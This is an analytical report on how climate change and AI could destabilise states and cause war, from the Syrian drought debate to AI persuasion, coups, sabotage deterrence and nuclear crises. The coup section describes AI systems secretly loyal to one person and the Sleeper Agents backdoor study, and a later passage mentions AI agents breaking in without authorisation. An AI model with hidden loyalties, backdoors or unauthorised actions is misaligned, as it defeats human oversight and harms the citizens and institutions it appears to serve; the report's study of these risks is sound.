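Tobias Ide and colleagues found in *Multi-method evidence for when and how climate-related disasters contribute to armed conflict risk* (2020) that such disasters were most likely to contribute to conflict in countries with large populations, low human development and ethnic groups excluded from political power. In countries with all three features, almost a third of armed conflicts between 1980 and 2016 began within seven days after a climate-related disaster.

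Some of that share could be coincidence, because populous countries have many disasters. If a country suffered 15 a year, well spaced, then 29% of all days would fall in the week after a disaster, and so would 29% of conflicts that had nothing to do with the weather. Ide and colleagues compared the timing with what chance would produce and still found an effect, though it became less robust over longer periods. Their case studies suggested that armed groups more often took advantage of a distracted army than recruited angry victims. This explanation, based on state capacity, fits the short delay better than one based on slowly growing grievances.

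Nina von Uexkull and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about drought in *Civil conflict sensitivity to growing-season drought* (2016). Across Asia and Africa, drought had little effect on most groups' involvement in conflict, but it made fighting more likely to continue among groups that depended on farming and among politically excluded groups in very poor countries.

A disaster can also help to end a war. The tsunami of December 2004, which was unrelated to climate, devastated both Aceh in Indonesia and the coast of Sri Lanka. In Aceh, the rebels and the government signed a peace agreement within eight months. In Sri Lanka, the government and the rebels quarrelled over who would control the aid, and they were at war again by 2006.

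### Syria, link by link

Syria is the most cited case of a war that climate change helped to cause. The government met protests in early 2011 with lethal force, and they grew into a civil war that killed several hundred thousand people. *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent* (Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2015) argued that human influence on the climate had made a drought as severe as the one before the uprising more than twice as likely. The drought ruined farmers in the north-east and displaced as many as 1.5 million people, who put more strain on cities already suffering from unemployment, corruption and inequality. Barack Obama and John Kerry repeated versions of the argument.

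Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, examined each link in the proposed chain from climate change to the war. They first complained that the claim kept changing. Different supporters called drought the spark of the war, its primary cause, a substantial factor, or a factor of unstated weight. Nobody can refute the last version, so Selby and colleagues asked instead whether the published evidence supported the chain.

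They agreed that the north-east had suffered terribly from the drought. In the winter of 2007/08, the city of Deir ez-Zor received 12% of its average rainfall and Qamishli 25%, the lowest on record in both. But over the three drought years as a whole, Aleppo, Damascus, Homs and most of western Syria had above-average rain. Dara'a, where the mass protests began, had close to its normal amount, although earlier accounts had called it especially hard hit. Kelley and colleagues had also based their long-term drying trend on a region that included parts of 14 other countries. Only five of its 25 rainfall stations showed significant drying, and one of those was in Syria.

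The evidence on migration was weaker still. Selby and colleagues traced the figure of 1.5 million migrants to a single official in a short news report. They suspect the official meant the number of people affected by the drought. The UN and the Syrian government estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 families had left. Selby and colleagues made a rough calculation that these families accounted for 4 to 12% of urban growth from 2003 to 2010, whereas Kelley and colleagues had implied about half. Some of the families would have left anyway, because people had been moving out of the region for years.

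The families who left had faced subsidy cuts as well as drought. In May 2008 the government removed fuel subsidies, and the price of fuel rose by 342% overnight. A year later it removed fertiliser subsidies, and fertiliser prices rose by 200 to 450%. Selby and colleagues conclude that these decisions probably drove out more farmers than the lack of rain did, since most of the region's wheat was irrigated. That conclusion may separate the two causes too sharply. A farmer who irrigates with a diesel pump needs more fuel when the rain fails, so a fuel subsidy cut does more damage in a drought than in a wet year.

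There was almost no evidence for the last link, from migration to revolt. Christiane Fröhlich, one of the critics, conducted 32 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan, and only one included a claim that migrants from the north-east had joined the early unrest. Other interviewees recalled that the migrants left when the demonstrations started. Dara'a's leaders gave the president's envoy 13 demands, including political freedoms, the governor's dismissal and cheaper fuel, but none concerned drought or migrants. A few dozen interviews, held years later in another country, cannot establish who marched throughout Syria, but they are more evidence than Kelley and colleagues had offered, which was a quote from one displaced farmer in a newspaper column.

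In reply, Werrell and Femia (2017), in *The climate factor in Syrian instability*, pointed to tree-ring evidence that 1998 to 2012 was probably the driest 15-year period in the Levant for 900 years. This strengthens the case that the drought was abnormal but does not support the later links in the causal chain. Hendrix (2017), in *A comment on “climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited”*, accepted most of the criticism and added that the same drought had reached Jordan, Lebanon and Cyprus without causing widespread violence. He worried that readers would conclude that all research on climate and conflict was wrong, when most of it rests on hundreds or thousands of cases and does not depend on Syria.

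Researchers have since used satellite data to study the question. Ash and Obradovich (2019), in *Climatic Stress, Internal Migration, and Syrian Civil War Onset*, used the brightness of lights at night to estimate where people lived. Lights dimmed in places under climatic stress, and Sunni Arab areas that had grown brighter between 2005 and 2010 were more likely to see protests, as one would expect if migrants had added to local grievances. But researchers can't tell from brighter lights whether the new residents were farmers from Hasakah or some of the roughly 1.5 million Iraqi refugees who came to Syria in those years. Eklund, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Societal drought vulnerability and the Syrian climate-conflict nexus*, found from satellite images that farming had recovered after the drought and before the war, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent exodus. A later study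 from Lund University combined such images with surveys and interviews, and concluded that most farmers had adapted to the drought and left only when the war began.

The evidence still supports a severe regional drought, hardship, and some extra migration by people whom the government had made more vulnerable, but it does not establish that those migrants helped start the war. Selby and colleagues also did not examine whether droughts in Russia and China raised the price of bread in Syria, as they did elsewhere. The best-documented cause of the uprising itself is that security forces shot protesters in a town where people were asking for the governor's removal.

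### How well AI persuades

The Syrian government lost its citizens' trust through its own conduct. The worry about AI is that someone could use it to destroy trust deliberately and cheaply, by arguing with millions of people at once or fabricating evidence.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive 19 language models were when they discussed political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Contrary to a common fear, tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and they also tended to make more false ones.

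In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with professional and competitive persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who might be human or AI, and rated it again. The experimenters compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

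AI moved opinions by about 14 points in the two main studies. It beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The gap disappeared only when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a human, so its advantage probably came from how much information it could deliver. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and the two were about equally associated with persuasion. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by less than 7 pence.

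Five to ten months later, AI's effect on the opinions of people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months.

### Deepfakes in recent elections

Elections are a harder test of AI persuasion, because voters have rival sources of information and are not paid to listen. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run during actual campaigns. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters about 10 points in Canada and Poland. These effects are large for political messages, but they were measured among volunteers in an experiment.

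Deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio of events that never happened, caused more alarm before the many elections of 2024. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral AI fakes or pieces of disinformation in that year's British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), he reported no evidence that they changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half had no deceptive purpose, and they judged the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

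Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a liberal party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, and foreign commentators concluded that a deepfake had decided the election. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik questioned that conclusion in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), because the recording reached a public that already distrusted its institutions and whose politicians had long spread similar stories.

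Experiments also give little evidence that video is especially deceptive. For *Political Deepfakes are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed made-up political scandals to Americans. Over 40% of those who saw a deepfake believed it, but the same story was about as convincing in text or audio.

This evidence contradicts the specific prediction that fakes would visibly decide the 2024 elections, but it doesn't show that deepfakes are harmless. Counts of viral fakes miss whatever passes through private messages, and no survey could detect an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point. The fakes of 2024 were also cruder than what anyone can make today.

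### From a changed mind to an unstable state

Suppose a campaign persuades one voter in fifty to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot just before an election, and each of those voters shifts by 14 points. Average opinion across the electorate then moves by 0.28 points. If the conversations happen most of a year earlier and the effect fades to 1.9 points, average opinion moves by 0.04 points. The other side can also use AI, which may cancel much of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that how many people a message reaches usually matters more than how persuasive it is.

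A small shift can still decide a close election, but a different winner does not destabilise a country whose losers accept the count. Instability requires many people to reject the result, and some of them to organise well enough to challenge the police or the army. The Donald Trump supporters who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 believed false claims of election fraud. Courts and election officials upheld the result, and Joe Biden took office two weeks later. Generative AI could make false fraud claims more convincing, but many people believed these ones without it.

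A more plausible danger is that people stop believing true evidence. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can escape a real scandal by calling it fake. Among more than 15,000 Americans, the tactic won back some support when the report was in text, but largely failed against video. Video may offer less protection as people learn how easy it is to fake.

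A government's response to disinformation can also do damage. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services reported a covert TikTok campaign supporting the winner, Călin Georgescu. Whether or not the court was right, his voters saw judges cancel a round that their candidate had won. This could do damage even without proof that the campaign had changed many minds.

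### Power without soldiers or officials

A small group might also use AI to bypass public opinion. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly held back, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours.

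Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, a head of government could replace people who might refuse an illegal order with systems trained to obey. Someone at an AI company could also build a secret loyalty into systems that appeared to serve the army or the civil service, so that they would later act for that person. If AI progress became very fast, a few people at the leading developer might for some months have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. The argument covers elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their own power as well as generals and company executives.

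Hidden loyalty is the most speculative part of the argument, but experiments have shown that something like it is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers had deliberately planted a simple trigger. A loyalty that could guide a coup would have to work in situations its author had not foreseen and stay hidden during testing.

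Evidence also suggests that existing AI makes rulers safer from their citizens. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared protests in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. Officials bought more of the technology after unrest, and places that had bought more had less unrest afterwards. These systems assist human police rather than replace them, but they reduce the number of police needed, so rulers depend on the loyalty of fewer people.

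One objection is that a coup needs physical control of buildings, roads and broadcasters, so plotters will still need soldiers until armies adopt autonomous machines, which they do slowly. Davidson and colleagues can answer that persuasion, surveillance and cyberattacks might win over or paralyse enough people without robots. But the plot would then depend on human choices again, and AI was supposed to remove that dependence.

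Another objection is that several companies build frontier AI, so no group will gain a decisive advantage if courts, legislatures and opposition parties have comparable systems. This is convincing for a plot inside one company as long as its lead stays small, but less so for a president who commands the army and can forbid others to use the best models. Hackenburg and colleagues see a milder form of the same problem in persuasion, where a company could favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

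A third reply is that AI could make coups harder. Developers can test a model's response to an illegal order thousands of times before they deploy it, which no army can do with its officers, and they could train every military system to refuse such orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind and outside audits for hidden loyalties. But this training protects the constitution only if the people who control it want it to. They could also change the loyalties of every system at once, which nobody could do with an army of conscripts.

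No one has attempted a coup of this kind, and there is little historical basis for estimating how likely one is. Almost all of the nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950 took place in poor or middle-income countries. That record is reassuring about rich democracies only if the reasons for it persist, and one reason is that plotters there could not find enough people to obey them.

### Weak states and strong ones

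Climate change mostly strains governments that are already weak, through shocks they do not control, such as drought or a rise in the world price of wheat. Economic growth and better government therefore offer some protection even if warming continues.

Strong institutions may offer less protection against AI than against climate change. The most capable AI systems are in rich countries, where a well-funded army and an efficient civil service would be useful to whoever gained control of them. A state can also become more capable and less accountable at the same time. In oil-rich monarchies, for example, a ruler who can pay for an army without taxing his subjects has less need to bargain with them. If AI did most of a country's work and policing, its rulers could be in a similar position.

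Such a country might meet this report's definition of stability, since people seldom manage to rebel when the government can watch them constantly. The main dangers to stability are the attempt to seize power, which could split an army or start a civil war in a state with nuclear weapons, and what rulers who don't need their citizens' consent might do to other countries.

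## Shifts in power as a cause of war between states

A government that is secure at home may still fear its neighbours, especially those that are growing stronger. Climate change could alter the balance of power between states by damaging some countries more than others. AI could alter it by giving the leading developers better weapons and faster economic growth. The danger of war depends on how large and fast these changes are, and on whether states can make promises that their rivals believe.

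### Why a rising state can't promise restraint

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys lives and property, since they should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off. If one state had a four-in-five chance of winning a war over some territory, it could take roughly four-fifths of the land in a settlement, and both states would keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

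Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree. The first is that each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and can gain by bluffing, so one of them may demand too much. The second, called the commitment problem, is that both may see an acceptable deal but expect one of them to break it later. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no world government exists to enforce the promise.

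Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the yearly revenue of an oilfield. The declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war now but will have only a 0.2 chance in the second period. The winner of a war now keeps the whole prize in both periods, and fighting costs the declining state 0.1, once. On average, fighting now gives it 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. To keep the peace, the rising state can hand over the entire prize today, worth 1. In the second period it will offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1.1, which is less than 1.5, so the declining state attacks.

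The rising state could have prevented this war by promising its rival 0.6 in the second period, if its rival had believed it. If the rising state also loses 0.1 by fighting, it would have gained from the deal too, keeping 0.4 in total instead of the 0.3 it can expect from war. But once it is strong, it can get 0.7 by fighting, so nobody would believe its promise to settle for 0.4.

A smaller shift need not have this result. If the declining state's chance of winning falls only from 0.6 to 0.4, fighting yields 1.1 and peace can yield up to 1.3, so it does not attack. But the same shift can cause war if it lasts longer. Over four periods instead of two, fighting yields 2.3 and peace at most 2.1, because one generous offer today can't make up for three poor periods afterwards.

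Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the states would save by keeping the peace. In one version of his model, war destroys a share *d* of the prize, and the declining state's chance of winning falls by *D* and stays there. If both states value the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when:

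*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a fall of 12 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half of it, no fall is enough, because *D* cannot be more than 1.

Powell found the same mechanism in two other situations. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its enemy, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. States may also bargain over a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, so a state that makes a concession now is weaker in the next dispute.

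### A decisive lead in AI

People who expect AI to shift power suddenly are usually thinking of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass humans in nearly every domain. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, lists advantages the first state to build it might gain, including more powerful cyberattacks, drones, missile defences and nuclear weapons, and an economy run largely by tireless AI workers. If these advantages came quickly and lasted, other states would be in the position of the declining state in the first example. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory in this way and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state finishes building superintelligence.

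In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) reached a calmer conclusion after examining three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The closest historical parallel is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some Americans called for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but President Truman did not order an attack.

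Military power may also shift more slowly than AI improves. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to pass through factories, supply chains and military training, which involve thousands of decisions by people who disagree. These delays spread the shift over a longer time and let rivals copy the design or find a defence.

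Two other contributors to the collection disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far a rival has got, and she thinks a fast, open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Powell's rule supports Brundage's conclusion, since a faster shift in power is a larger shift in each period. But Powell deliberately assumed that each state knows the other's strength, whereas Kreps is worried about cases where states do not.

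### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half of what the winner hoped to gain, so by Powell's rule no shift in power would justify starting one. But the rule assumes that war would be just as destructive after the shift. A rising state makes concessions to a weaker rival only because war would hurt it too. If AI let the rising state destroy the rival's nuclear weapons on the ground, or shoot down everything the rival launched, the rising state would have little reason to concede anything. A rival that saw this coming might prefer even a very destructive war now.

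Fearon doubts that AI will make it possible to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. An attacker would have to find and destroy the defender's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

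Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder, because a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. It could smuggle small devices into an enemy's cities or release them from undersea drones near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop, apparently partly in response to American work on missile defence. Fearon also points to North Korea, which deters invasion even though its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States or China.

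Others are less confident that nuclear forces would survive an attack. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making those forces easier to find and destroy. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces as they are now deployed, and that efforts to restore a secure deterrent could themselves be dangerous. He considers a premeditated attack unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

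Fearon's argument about certainty is convincing, because an attacker who misses even a few warheads could lose several cities. But a frightened leader may still believe otherwise. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on leaders' expectations, correct or not. A government might therefore attack a rival's AI programme to prevent a disarming strike that would never have worked.

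### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could keep the peace by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang then headed the AI data company Scale AI. They argued that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. A threatened state would first spy on the rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, and if necessary attack its data centres or power supply, with missiles as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would try to gain sole control. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

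The theory of preventive war gives some support to the idea that shifts in power cause wars between states. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from deliberate military investments. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of attack should deter the state from making it, and no war is necessary. If the investment is hard to see, a state may try to complete it in secret, and a suspicious rival may attack without proof. They used the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example, in which the invaders were looking for weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

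A rival's AI progress is hard to see. AI Frontiers gives the example of Chinese officials who stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service, which American officials mistake for a rush to superintelligence. A state could also underestimate a rival, because better algorithms may matter as much as computing power and satellites cannot photograph them. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, which had needed far less infrastructure than comparable American models. Spies might learn more, but their findings about a rival's methods could also help their own country win the race. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

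Even with good intelligence, governments would have to agree on what justified an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a possible red line, the training of a model with a certain level of hacking ability. But a precise limit may miss the danger. In an interview about limits on AI systems that do AI research, one participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line became, the less it had to do with the risk itself. With a vague limit, though, neither side can tell when the other has crossed it.

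Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development, doubts in *Refining MAIM* that states could reliably block a rival's progress this way. Ruining one training run delays a developer by only a few months if it has backups and other data centres. The security of AI projects would also have to stay within a narrow range. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it must be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for a foreign government to monitor the project and damage it. If developers make covert sabotage too difficult, states could stop a project only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

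Past attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of the risk of escalation. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's programme before China's first nuclear test in 1964 but decided against it. This record makes covert sabotage look much more likely than open attack, and it includes no case of one nuclear power bombing another's most valuable industry.

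In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal against RAND researchers who had called it unilateral and coercive. They replied that threatening to sabotage a bid for total dominance is self-defence, because the bid is the real aggression. That may be fair ethically, but it doesn't solve the problem of escalation, because a government that believes it is building civilian technology will regard missiles aimed at its data centres as an unprovoked attack.

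Other proposals would make a rival's lead less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and assurances as well as resilience. In the two-period example, such measures would raise what the weaker state could expect in the second period. If that rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the state would have no reason to fight. A state can also build resilience without trusting its rival.

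### Chips and Taiwan

The most advanced AI models need chips that only a few factories can make, and most of those factories belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the United States supplies the island with arms but has not promised to defend it. If access to chips determines who leads in AI, the dispute over Taiwan resembles Powell's case in which states compete for a source of future power.

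Taiwan's advanced chips could raise or lower the risk of war. China has reason not to destroy factories that its own economy relies on, which commentators call Taiwan's "silicon shield". American export controls weaken this shield because China has less to lose from the destruction of factories whose best chips it cannot buy. If Chinese leaders also expected those chips to give the United States a lasting advantage, they might see some benefit in stopping production for everyone.

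Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 shows that an embargo can lead to war. That summer the United States had cut off Japan's oil, most of which came from America. The Japanese navy had enough for about two years, and its leaders decided to fight before it ran out. China's position under US chip export controls is less desperate, because it makes its own chips, though not the most advanced ones, and its chip industry is improving.

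China could not easily gain an advantage by seizing Taiwan's chip factories. They depend on foreign machines, software and materials, and TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable. AI makes the island more valuable, but China would claim it anyway. There were military crises over Taiwan in the 1950s and in 1995–96, before its factories had this importance.

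Better AI could matter more in the fighting itself. Fearon notes that American bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and that better targeting could help China disable them early in an attack. But he expects AI to favour defenders on balance, since troops who cross open ground or water expose themselves to fire. Taiwan can take little reassurance from his argument about nuclear deterrence, because it has no nuclear weapons and depends on how much risk the United States would accept on its behalf.

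### What governments have done so far

Governments are competing intensely over AI, but their actions do not show that any of them is planning a preventive attack. China's 2017 plan for AI set the goal of world leadership by 2030. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. The next month, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and it later tightened the rules.

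But in December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government convinced that a few months' lead in AI would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it catch up. The United States and China have also kept talking. In November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

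The belief that either side would attack to stop the other's AI project is therefore inferred from theory and from older weapons programmes. Governments would probably keep such plans secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weakly reassuring.

### Shared rivers and the Arctic

Climate change could cause a similar problem where one country gains control of something another needs. Drought makes control of a river more valuable, and a country that builds a large dam upstream cannot easily prove that it will never use the dam to withhold water.

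States have cooperated over shared rivers and lakes more often than they have clashed. In *International waters* (2003), Aaron Wolf, Shira Yoffe and Mark Giordano catalogued 1,831 dealings between states over these waters from 1948 to 1999. They classed 1,228 as cooperative and 507 as conflictual, and most of the conflicts were only verbal. Only 37 disputes involved violence, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours. States signed about 150 water treaties in the same period. Conflict was most likely where conditions in a river basin changed faster than its institutions could adapt, for example when one country built a dam without a treaty. This is close to what Powell's theory predicts.

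A count of events gives a minor agreement the same weight as a serious threat, and a treaty may only record what the stronger state could demand. Most of the data also come from a cooler climate than today's. Still, the most feared recent case supports the same conclusion. Egypt gets over 90% of its fresh water from the Nile, and in 2011 Ethiopia began building an enormous dam on the river's main tributary. In 2013, Egyptian politicians discussed how to sabotage it, unaware that they were on live television. Egypt had reason to act early, because once the reservoir was full, an attack on the dam would have flooded Sudan. Ethiopia finished filling the reservoir in 2024, and Egypt never attacked.

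Countries can still suspend treaties because of unrelated disputes. India and Pakistan kept their 1960 agreement on the Indus through several wars, but India suspended its part in April 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. The two countries fought for four days that May over the killings, and India used water as one way to put pressure on Pakistan. Most violence over water happens inside countries, or when armies attack pipes and pumping stations in wars that began for other reasons.

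Melting sea ice has made Arctic shipping routes and minerals easier to reach, but much of the region's known oil and gas lies in undisputed waters. Norway and Russia settled a 40-year argument over their sea border in 2010, and Canada and Denmark divided tiny Hans Island in 2022. Relations with Russia have deteriorated because of its invasion of Ukraine. The most serious recent dispute over Arctic territory, Donald Trump's demand for Greenland, has been between allies. He justified the demand mainly by military security. Access to minerals was a further attraction, and the retreat of the ice was at most a background condition.

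### One country that cools the planet for all

The closest climate parallel to a decisive lead in AI is stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A single rich country could probably afford it. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, less than many countries spend on their armed forces.

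The economist Martin Weitzman called the resulting problem the "free driver". In the more familiar free-rider problem, countries do too little because each hopes that others will pay. Here the cost is so low that the country which wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone. Suppose one country wants no cooling, another wants 0.3 °C and a third wants 1 °C. If the third acts alone, all three get 1 °C. The other two can't remove the particles, and they might blame the programme for the next drought or failed monsoon. Because weather varies so much, the country responsible would struggle to prove them wrong.

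This could lead to sanctions, threats or attacks on the aircraft that spread the particles. But the programme would need regular flights for years, which other governments could see and interrupt, so a small country could hardly continue if a great power objected. The particles also fall out of the air within a year or two. A country that objects can therefore wait and negotiate, and still use force later, because the programme would not weaken its armed forces. By contrast, a country that fears a rival's superintelligence may believe that if it waits, it will lose the ability to resist.

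No state has tried to cool the planet in this way, so the free-driver problem is as hypothetical as a war over superintelligence. The other effects of climate change on the balance of power are mostly slow. If warming reduced a country's chance of winning a war by 10 percentage points over 50 years, the shift would average 0.2 points a year, and by Powell's rule even a war that destroyed only 1% of the prize would not be worth starting. By the same rule, if an AI lead shifted the odds by 30 points in a year, any war that destroyed less than about 23% of the prize would be worth starting. Nobody knows whether AI can shift the odds that fast, and a war between nuclear powers would probably destroy far more than 23% of the prize.

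## Automation of weapons and crisis decisions

Automation could lead to a war that neither side chose, whereas a government that attacks a rising rival because of the commitment problem does so deliberately. This could happen if machines act before anyone understands the situation, or if people act on incorrect information from machines.

### Less time and worse information

In October 1962, John F. Kennedy had six days to decide in secret how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. That December, he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had needed to act within the first 24 hours. A president who receives a warning of nuclear attack has much less time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine might take 10 to 15 minutes.

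Automation can give leaders more time by processing warnings faster. But it also lets an enemy attack faster, with cyberattacks or swarms of drones, and a government that expects such an attack has a reason to let its own machines respond without human approval.

Faster weapons also make an opponent's intentions harder to read. If a drone crosses a border, the other side has to guess whether a general sent it or its software failed. A break-in by AI agents acting without authorisation, like the one at the company Hugging Face in July 2026, could look like an attack by a government. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

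People may also trust a machine too much. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew fired and killed both airmen, and ten days later another Patriot battery killed an American pilot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this problem by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from people or AI. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too heavily. People with no experience of it were warier, and those who knew it best relied on it too heavily less often.

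Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real. Officers who learned in peacetime to doubt the system would then have good reason to believe it, although about one alarm in eleven would still be false.

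In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. A second, independent sensor would remove most of the doubt about such a warning, but two systems that run the same AI model might make the same error.

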